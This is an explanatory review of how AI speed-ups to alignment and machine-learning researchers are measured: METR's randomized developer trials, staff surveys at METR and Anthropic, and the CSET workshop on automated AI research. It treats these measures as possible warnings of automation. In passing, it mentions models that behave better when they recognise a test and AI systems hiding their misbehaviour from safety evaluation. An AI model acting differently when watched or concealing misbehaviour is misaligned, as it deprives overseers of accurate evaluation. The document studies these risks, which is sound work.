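# Measured AI uplift to alignment and machine-learning researchers as an early sign of automation

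## What research uplift is and why it might warn of automation

Research uplift is the change in a researcher's work when they have access to AI tools, compared with the same researcher without them. The idea has developed mostly around people who work on AI. Some do AI research and development, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Others do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and checks whether they do. Companies measure uplift partly to learn what their tools are worth. But the leading AI companies also aim to fully automate AI research, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Rising uplift might be an early sign that they are getting closer to that goal.

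An alignment researcher might suspect that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and want to measure the difference. She writes code that gives the model the same requests with and without signs that it is being tested. She launches the runs on a computing cluster and restarts the ones that crash. Then she reads the results, discovers that half the effect comes from a badly worded prompt, and decides what to try next. Chan and colleagues similarly divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes the coding), running them and analysing the results. AI could help with any of these, though it is unlikely to help equally with each. An agent, meaning an AI model that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a code editor or a cluster, can write experiment code. It is much harder to test whether an agent can tell the researcher which experiment is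 worth her next two weeks, and Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas.

### Speed, value and progress

Research uplift can mean several things. Speed uplift is how many times faster a researcher completes a given set of tasks with AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable her total output is with AI, whatever tasks she chooses. Progress acceleration is how many times faster a field or laboratory advances because of AI.

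An example shows how these differ. It is adapted from a note on how people reshuffle their tasks by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Suppose the researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, she spends 20 hours coding four experiments, at five hours each, and the other 20 reading results and choosing what to do next. AI cuts the coding to one hour per experiment but doesn't speed up the rest of her work. She still splits her week evenly, so she now codes 20 experiments.

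Estimating value requires an assumption about how much an extra experiment is worth when she has no extra time to read it. METR's example multiplies the two kinds of output together and takes the square root. We can extend the estimate to the whole laboratory by assuming that all her colleagues gain as much as she does. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation: the speed-up of research labour to the power 0.55, times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. In this example, computing power stays the same.

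| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on the old week's tasks | 40 hours without AI ÷ 24 hours with it | 1.67× |
| Speed uplift on the new week's tasks | 120 hours without AI ÷ 40 hours with it | 3× |
| Value uplift | √(20 × 20) ÷ √(4 × 20) | 2.24× |
| Progress acceleration | 2.24 to the power 0.55 | 1.56× |

So she can truthfully say that AI makes her three times as fast, but her laboratory moves only about one and a half times as fast because twenty experiments now need the machines that used to run four.

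Both speed figures divide the hours that a basket of tasks would take without AI by the hours it takes with AI, a method METR sets out in a mathematical supplement. They differ only in the basket. The old basket leaves out what she gains by moving her time towards work that AI has made faster. The new one counts as saved some hours that she would never have spent, since nobody without AI would have coded twenty experiments in that week. METR calls this change in the mix of tasks "task substitution". Its extreme case is the "Cadillac task", which a person does only because AI has made it quick. An example would be an interactive dashboard for data that could have gone in a plain table.

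Value uplift should therefore lie between the two speed figures. METR derives this ordering by assuming that people allocate their time optimally and know how much AI helps with each task. Real people misjudge how much AI helps, or use it on something today to be better at it next year, and METR allows that the ordering could then reverse.

Even a perfect measure of value uplift would not fully measure how much AI speeds up AI progress. Kwa defines his version as "serial" uplift, meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher work some number of times faster at everything. "Parallel" uplift would mean that AI is as useful as having that many times more researchers, which is generally worth less because people working side by side have to wait for one another's results. METR (2026), explaining the design of a survey of technical workers, treats an individual's value uplift as only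 a proxy for the acceleration of AI progress, since it leaves out changes in how a laboratory organises itself and any research that AI systems do on their own.

### The automation window

The automation window is the period in which AI can do much of alignment research but cannot yet do catastrophic harm. During it, a laboratory could put far more labour into alignment than it could hire, using systems whose failures it would survive. The window has no sharp start or end. It may also never exist, because AI systems could become dangerous before they become good at alignment research.

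Someone deciding where to put human alignment work needs to know about both ends of the window. If it opens next year, a two-year project of routine experiments would be a poor use of people, because agents could repeat most of it in weeks. Those people might do better to prepare what the agents will need (computing budgets, well-posed problems, ways of checking the answers) or to take the work that agents will do worst. David Demitri Africa argued in March 2026 that AI is automating the execution of research but not the judgement, and drew conclusions about where human effort and funding should go. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that empirical alignment research is easier to evaluate than conceptual research, and so easier to automate. This is a reason to prioritise conceptual work for human researchers.

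The end of the window matters because waiting for the agents is risky. If the window lasts only three months, a funder who left work for them will have neither the human research nor the automated research. Advance warning would let the funder start the human work sooner, or press for slower development while that could still help.

Uplift among alignment researchers is evidence about when the window opens. Uplift among researchers who make AI more capable affects when it closes, since two years of progress takes one if the laboratory moves twice as fast. The two kinds of uplift may not rise together. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. They recommend that companies compare progress in automating each kind of research. A single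 company-wide multiplier would obscure the difference.

### Two hypotheses about what comes first

A leading indicator is a measurement that moves before the event it is meant to predict. A coincident indicator moves with the event, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Economists use all three to track recessions. Building permits tend to fall before a downturn, industrial production falls during it, and the average length of unemployment often keeps rising after the downturn ends.

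Chan and colleagues classify tests of AI capabilities as leading indicators of automation. Uplift lags behind capabilities because researchers have to adopt the tools and learn to use them, but it could still appear before AI does the research on its own. Whether it does depends on which of two hypotheses is right.

The first hypothesis is that uplift rises gradually before automation. AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, making researchers somewhat faster with each one. Several forecasting models follow this pattern. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier ones, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, which split research and development into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating 100%. If this hypothesis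 is right, a planner who saw the uplift multiplier rise from 1.3 one year to 2 the next would have real warning that automation was coming.

The rival hypothesis is that uplift stays modest until AI automates the last human steps. If 20 of the researcher's 40 hours go to work that AI can't do, AI can at most double her speed, however good the coding agents become (computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law). Once an AI system can do that work too, the limit disappears all at once. Under this hypothesis, uplift would at best rise at the same time as automation, and low uplift would be compatible with automation being ten weeks or ten years away. Tracking which steps still need a person would give better warning.

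Progress acceleration could be an even later sign of automation. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power for experiments to limit progress even with abundant AI labour. A laboratory might therefore automate most of its research labour well before its progress sped up noticeably.

### What the CSET workshop agreed and disagreed on

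In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a private day-and-a-half meeting on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), published the following January, reports the findings. The participants included people with opposing views, such as Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast automation, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, a case for slower change.

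They agreed that AI companies already used their own best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. They also agreed that more automation would probably mean less human oversight of research, and that faster progress would leave everyone less time to react. They broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven improvements to AI compound very quickly, is possible and warrants preparation now. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise", because the acceleration could happen inside a company with few outward signs.

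The disagreement was over speed, and over whether progress would accelerate or level off. Participants kept talking past one another, and the organisers traced this to different pictures of how automation works:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing fraction of the research, the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and far beyond, and faster progress soon clears away whatever was hard to automate.
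- **Fizzle.** Automation grows in the same way, but the scientific returns are too small to drive further compounding, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some activities and never the rest, which go on setting the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution from them, so people stay central even if progress is fast.

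An uplift curve would look much the same early on whether an explosion or a fizzle followed. This is an example of one of the organisers' main findings, that evidence may not settle the argument in advance. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics take it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blame bad software tooling that someone will soon fix. When AI automates a larger share of tasks, optimists expect this to speed up automation of the rest, while sceptics reply that the easy tasks were automated first.

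Participants also disagreed about whether AI that can automate AI research would be capable of much else. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected it to need costly data and slow trial and error in each new field. The organisers infer that there could be a lag between automation inside companies and large effects outside them. The disagreement also matters for the automation window, because if the second view is right, AI could become very useful to alignment researchers some time before it could do catastrophic harm.

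Everyone thought it was worth having better indicators for tracking automation. Toner and colleagues sort the candidates into measures of broad AI capabilities, benchmarks of AI research tasks, and signs of how companies use AI internally. The first two may change earlier, because capability precedes adoption. Internal signs reflect real use but probably change later. For the benchmarks, they propose a ladder of tasks that runs from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. Data on the top rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one lower rung to the next. Their list does not name measured productivity multipliers. The closest entry is researchers' qualitative impressions, which they mark as valuable and easy to collect. Two months later, Chan and colleagues filled that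 gap with fourteen metrics, including staff surveys of productivity and comparisons of people working with and without AI.

The participants also disagreed about how much companies should have to disclose, and outside pressure for disclosure has continued. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) builds on CSET's findings and recommends disclosure of each company's progress towards automating its research, among other things. Once such numbers are published, someone still has to decide what follows from them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Anthropic has reported several such metrics but has not proposed a threshold at which they would trigger limits.

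### What each measurement compares AI against

Every way of measuring uplift needs a baseline for what researchers would do without AI, and much of what can go wrong comes from the choice of baseline. A randomized trial observes the baseline directly, because developers do a randomly chosen share of their tasks without AI. However, METR (2026) reported in February that many developers had become unwilling to work without AI on half their tasks. A survey relies on respondents' guesses about how their month would have gone without AI. An AI judge, a model that rates or labels work, can read a coding agent's logs and estimate how long each task would have taken an unaided person. METR (2026) tried this on its own staff and cautions that the resulting time saving is not a productivity multiplier, since it covers only the tasks people did with AI. AI judges can also rate work on a scale of automation,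 such as Epoch AI's, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Company counts of merged code, experiments or running agents compare the present with the company's own past. Contests give agents and human researchers the same problem and compare their results. A time horizon compares a model with human working hours by measuring the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Measures of the field's pace, such as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, compare current progress with the earlier trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking these measures together with task-level figures such as the share of code that agents write.

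## Randomized trials of developers working with and without AI

If developers use AI only on tasks that suit it, nobody can tell how much of their speed comes from the AI and how much from the choice of task. Randomized trials solve this problem by randomly assigning when developers may use AI. METR has run two such trials with open-source developers. In the first, AI slowed them down. The second suggests a speed-up, but METR considers its figures unreliable because so many developers by then disliked working without AI.

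### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large (over a million lines of code on average) and strict about the code they accepted. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the trial ran as follows:

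1. The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features. They split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks where they could.
2. They forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
4. They did the tasks in any order they liked, usually while recording their screens. When the coin allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
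5. They submitted the code to the project, made whatever changes the reviewer asked for, and reported their total working time.

The tasks had to be defined before METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. If METR had just counted finished tasks, a developer could have looked more productive with AI by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues then fitted this equation to the times:

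log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Logarithms make the effect proportional, so ten extra minutes on a one-hour task count the same as twenty on a two-hour task. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, and it can't bias the comparison because the developers made it before they knew whether they would have AI. β measures the effect of AI, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. With β at about 0.17, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it.

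That 19% increase was the main result. Simply comparing average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, because the coin flips assigned slightly longer tasks to the AI group. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the other group. The equation corrects for this imbalance.

METR (2026) gives the confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI didn't make these developers much faster, but weaker evidence about how much slower it made them. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, so the interval mostly describes uncertainty about these 16 people, and the result for another 16 might differ by more than it suggests.

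### The gap between believed and measured speed

Before randomization, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. It had actually made them about 0.84 times as fast. Becker and colleagues also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whose predictions were no more accurate. The economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

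The developers' time forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They also seem to have logged their hours honestly. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their reported times and 25% by the length of the recordings. They misjudged only how work with AI compared with work without it, and no developer saw the same task done both ways.

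One possible reason is that AI made the work easier without making it faster. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. Some said this took less effort, while others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, an article for IBM, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, what explained the gap. Rush called it a question "that our work does not fully speak to".

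This result is a reason for caution about surveys in which people estimate how fast they would have been without AI, including METR's own survey of technical workers. But it can't be used as a correction factor for those estimates, because sixteen maintainers with early-2025 tools may have misjudged AI's effect on their speed in a different way, or by a different amount, from researchers who now use agents all day.

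### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. Over-optimism probably led developers to use AI when they would have been better off without it. The developers also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task where they rated themselves expert. The size and age of the projects made the work harder for the AI, which one developer said "started editing random other parts of the file". Much of what a maintainer knows was never written down, such as which odd-looking line keeps an old version working. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up its output.

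Six other explanations looked unlikely. For instance, an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI. Developers also rarely cheated, using AI in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks where the rules forbade it.

The other nine explanations remain open, including practice. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI. This might mean that the tool takes a long time to master or that this developer had got worse at working without it, and Becker and colleagues can't tell which. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation separately, so the five likely causes are better read as informed guesses.

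### Earlier trials that found speed-ups

The slowdown surprised people partly because earlier trials had found speedups. The best-known is a 2023 experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. According to Becker and colleagues, developers with Copilot were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests. Few developers spend their days on work like this, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs.

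Zheyuan Cui and colleagues later ran trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm (*One Developer Is All You Need*, 2026). Access to AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers, according to the summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

Cui and colleagues studied real work but used a looser measure, the number of pull requests (packages of code that a developer submits for review). Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise that number without helping developers get more done. Recent company data support the objection. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI at different times. Their study wasn't randomized, but it tracked both code and finished work. Coding agents raised the number of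 pull requests by 23% and the lines of code by 30%. The number of completed work items didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Much of the extra code got stuck in review, where it took longer to check and needed more corrections.

The earlier studies also used older tools. Five of the six that Becker and colleagues compare with their own used models weaker than GPT-4, and the sixth didn't report its model. This makes the difference in results more surprising, because the developers in METR's trial had better AI and got less from it. The most natural explanation is that they needed less help. Someone who has maintained a project for five years often already knows the fix, while a junior developer in an unfamiliar codebase has a lot to look up.

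So METR's result doesn't overturn the earlier ones. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft developers, describes the controlled experiments as mostly positive, though a few found no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking AI output. The results can't be averaged into a single figure because the studies measure different things. Wittig and Mailach reviewed the research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) and found 187 different markers of productivity or closely related concepts. A typical study used five.

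### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among developers. It covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from −38% to +9%. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from −15% to +9%.

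Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The new developers had a smaller estimated saving, even though their projects included smaller and newer ones, where the explanations for the first slowdown would predict a bigger benefit from AI. With intervals this wide, the difference may well be noise.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. But it calls its new data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup, mainly because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. One developer invited back from the first trial was torn about helping because "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the inconvenience.

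Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined the study told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks and we know how long each would take with and without AI.

| Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Submitted to the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 2.2 | Yes |
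| 5 to 8 | 2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | 5 | 1 | No |

AI would cut the time for all ten tasks from 26 hours to 17.2, a saving of 34%, but would cut the time for the eight submitted tasks only from 16 hours to 15.2, a saving of 5%. METR's logarithmic method, which weights every task equally regardless of length, gives a similar result, with the saving falling from 31% to 6%. Even with fair coin flips, the trial would underestimate the saving across this developer's work as a whole, because randomization balances only the tasks that enter the trial.

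Some tasks also dropped out after being randomly assigned. Developers were sometimes less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. If developers abandon long, tedious tasks when they can't use AI, the average time for the remaining no-AI tasks will be too low, making AI look less useful than it is.

Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer might set an agent to work on one task and turn to another while it runs. If she logs the whole period for both tasks, AI looks slower than it is. If she logs only the minutes she spent typing instructions, she leaves out the effort of switching between tasks. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, and a comparison of hours doesn't measure that.

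METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers, though it adds that the missing tasks and people seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. But that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI, whose experience would be the most informative about early automation. The bias should also grow as AI improves, since better tools make people less willing to work without them. Such a trial could therefore show little change from year to year while the real effect was rising quickly.

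### How much the effect differed between developers

Losing the people and tasks that AI helped most would matter much more if its benefits varied widely than if they were about equal. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked for this variation using the data METR released. Overall, AI reduced task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and doesn't focus on how uncertain the estimates are.

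TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls each person's figure towards the group average to limit the influence of a few lucky tasks. The largest estimated saving was 25%. TFD then tried to account for the missing data by assuming that half the developers and half the tasks were absent and that these resembled the most AI-friendly ones in the sample. This raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%.

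TFD deliberately leaned towards high numbers, but its estimate may still be too low because it covers only tasks that people were willing to submit. One participant told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. If that is accurate, AI saves 90% of the time on such tasks, and including even a few of them would push the average saving well past 20%. But this is a self-report, and the first trial found that similar participants misjudged AI's effect on their speed. The released data can't show whether the missing tasks or the unreliability of self-reports matters more.

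### Other trial designs

METR has listed several ways to continue, including shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, since people may agree to give up AI for a few days when they wouldn't for months. Another option is to assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they might lose AI, but it would put off even more of the people who rely on it. It would also make a real effect harder to detect, because developers differ in many other ways.

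METR could also give everyone the same task, so that participants have no tasks to hold back. This would be less realistic, because a task that a stranger can start immediately needs little of the background knowledge that mattered so much in the first trial. METR's remaining options, none of which is a trial, are studying records of developers' work, asking better survey questions, and testing what agents can do alone.

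### From software maintenance to research

Both METR trials recruited open-source contributors, whose work differs from much of what researchers do. For example, an alignment researcher studying whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test writes new, fairly short code that she may throw away in a month. No reviewer will reject it over its style, and the AI can work on it without ten years of project history. Most of the conditions that seem to have slowed the maintainers are weaker here, so AI might speed up her coding more than it did theirs.

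Research at an AI company involves large, old codebases and expensive equipment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents succeed alone at different kinds of research work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates don't measure how much faster a person works with AI, but they do suggest that a trial of researchers could get very different results depending on which of these jobs its participants did.

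A coding trial also leaves out the time a researcher spends thinking about results. Kwa's simple model splits a researcher's week into coding and everything else. If coding took half her time before AI, and AI now cuts the time for each piece of code by 18%, as it did for METR's returning developers, her overall output rises by roughly 10%. At this small a gain, the result barely depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking time. That assumption becomes important only when AI makes coding several times faster.

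METR has since run a randomized experiment on a task closer to research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, gave each participant eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model, Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

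This design avoids the main problem of the late-2025 trial, because nobody has to give up AI and nobody chooses the task. But since everyone uses AI, it can't show how either group compares with people working unaided. The 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another on one task, from a note that METR labels as unpolished. It may also overstate the practical difference. If the Opus 4.6 group had nearly stopped improving by the fifth hour, a script only slightly faster than theirs would count as hours saved. Still, METR could repeat the comparison with each new model to see whether AI's help was growing, which is what an early warning requires, even if the starting level stayed unknown.

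Researchers can still compare AI-assisted work with unaided work, but they have to take steps to keep AI out of the unaided condition. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes an uplift study in which people tried to reproduce the results of published papers, some of them in machine learning. In one condition, they worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. In the other, they could use only documentation, forums and ordinary web search, and they had to add a code to every Google query to keep AI summaries out of the results.

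Reproducing a paper and speeding up a script are convenient tasks for trials because it is clear when they are done. It is harder to test whether AI helps an alignment researcher choose her next experiment, because that choice has no clear endpoint. Evaluators would have to wait months to see which experiments produced useful results, or ask experts to grade the plans, which works only if experts can recognise a good plan in advance.

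## What researchers and engineers report about their own speed-up

A questionnaire can cover everything a researcher did last month, including choices that a trial cannot time well. Respondents also keep their AI tools, whereas METR's late-2025 trial lost participants and tasks because people faced the prospect of working without AI. But respondents have to guess how they would have done without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial guessed so badly that they mistook a slowdown for a speed-up. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, typical answers range from about 1.4 times to 4 times, depending on who answered and how the question defined the gain.

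### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its staff's professional networks. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was far higher among METR's staff and their contacts. Roughly 70% of participants were paid, averaging $200. On average, participants had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for seven months.

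Only 2% of the people emailed responded, and those 349 people may have unusually strong views about AI. The medians therefore describe the respondents better than they describe the profession.

One question was about speed, meaning how much longer the respondent's tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value, which METR defined as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces the value questions, which in shortened form were:

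- **Copies:** How many people with your skills and knowledge, but no AI, would your team need to replace you?
- **Time:** How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- **Fraction:** How much of the value you deliver now could you still produce if you lost your AI tools?

The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because it counts time saved on work that nobody would have done by hand. For example, an academic who spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand could report a 3.9x speed-up for the week, even if the website has little value. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't wider.

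Answers also differed between the value questions. METR had meant the time and fraction questions to be equivalent, so that someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work would say she could produce half the value without it. But the fraction question drew the lowest answers, perhaps because people do their most important work first. For example, a researcher without AI might be able to deliver 70% of her usual value in a month, but need another month for the remaining 30% because it is slow to do by hand. She could truthfully give answers equivalent to 1.4x on the fraction question and 2x on the time question.

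A data columnist at the Financial Times tried the questions on his own job. He thought a month's work would have taken him an extra week without AI, and that he could produce about 80% of the value without it. Both answers come to 1.25x. But he considered only three of the five extra days critical to the quality of his work, and wasn't sure readers would have missed the rest. Without those two days, his multiplier falls to about 1.15x. The result depends on what the respondent counts as valuable, and the columnist suggests that managers and customers might decide differently.

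METR also asked one of the value questions about 2025 and 2027. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027, a rise of 54% over the past year and an expected rise of 25% over the next. The 2025 figure is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial mistakenly believed they had at the time, so the agreement shows only that the two groups held similar beliefs.

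The trend could be right even if the level is wrong. If every answer were 1.5 times too high, the true series would be 0.87x, 1.33x and 1.67x, so AI would have slowed respondents down in 2025, but the yearly growth rate would be the same. The trend may also be wrong, though, because respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, and someone impressed by this year's tools may remember last year's as less useful than they were. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also show whether the gain they report in 2027 matches the one they predicted.

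### Checks on METR's answers

METR gave respondents points for contradictions in their answers, such as three points for saying that AI raised the value of their work but lowered their speed, or the reverse. It removed 10 of the 359 respondents for having too many points. About a third had none, and the most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Most of the results barely change with a stricter or looser cut-off, but the 3x median for speed changes more.

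Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, so participants were probably not guessing at random. But consistency is a weak test of accuracy, because someone who misjudges what her month would have been like without AI will repeat the same error in every answer. METR adds that participants might have noticed the consistency check and adjusted their answers to fit.

METR also examined the seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could look at, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because what they described didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. METR had too little information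 to judge the remaining two. The review was small, informal and limited to extreme answers, so it doesn't show how far off a typical answer of 2x is.

METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group it studied. They knew about the earlier trial and may have corrected their answers for it, or over-corrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to shift time to tasks where it helps most. METR weakly favours the view that its staff were better calibrated, which would mean the other groups' medians are too high.

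METR also asked participants how much money they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this broadly consistent with the reported gains but weak evidence for them. It didn't know participants' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from employer and location, and some people said they would pay more than their whole estimated salary. A deeper problem is that an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. Someone might pay to avoid tedious work even if AI added little to her output, or refuse to pay for a tool that doubled it because she wouldn't earn more.

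### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times about what they gain from its models. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive on average. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

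About half of the respondents answered a post on the company's internal channels. The rest replied to direct messages Anthropic sent to 207 people across 20 teams, 31% of whom responded. Anthropic acknowledges that people especially engaged with Claude may have been more likely to answer. Respondents were also evaluating their employer's product under their own names, since the form they filled in, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for a name.

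Respondents reported their productivity gains in bands, such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time. Fourteen percent chose the top band, "more than 100%". That band would include both people who thought Claude had slightly more than doubled their output and people who thought it had multiplied it by six.

Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, about 16% of all their work was new in this sense. If the new work also made up 16% of their output, counting it as worthless would shrink the 50% gain to 26%. That is too harsh, because the new work included larger experiments and useful exploration as well as "nice-to-have" dashboards. But the estimated gain depends heavily on how much the new work is worth.

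Anthropic also asked about time and output separately for each kind of task. On average, people reported spending slightly less time on each kind and producing considerably more. But some reported spending much more time, either because they had to clean up Claude's code or because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. If Anthropic had asked only about time saved, that persistence would have counted as a loss.

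By March 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a poll of 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output as they would have without AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

This wording should rule out projects that people took on only because AI made them easy. If respondents followed it closely, 4x is roughly the speed-up on their old work, and by METR's reasoning the gain in value would be even larger. But it seems more likely that many gave a general impression. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, but it still finds the overall claim plausible.

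Anthropic's figures, put in order of date, seem to show a steep rise:

| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | Extra work done in the same time | 1.2× |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | Extra work done in the same time | 1.5× |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff using Opus 4.6 | Productivity gain | about 2× |
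| March 2026 | 130 research staff using Mythos Preview | Output on projects they would have done anyway | about 4× |

Only the first two rows come from the same people answering the same question. In later rows, the sample, wording and answer options changed along with the model, and the 2025 form could not record a gain of 4x. The apparent doubling in early 2026 may therefore come partly from these survey changes, though some of it could be real, because Mythos Preview was considerably more capable than Opus 4.6.

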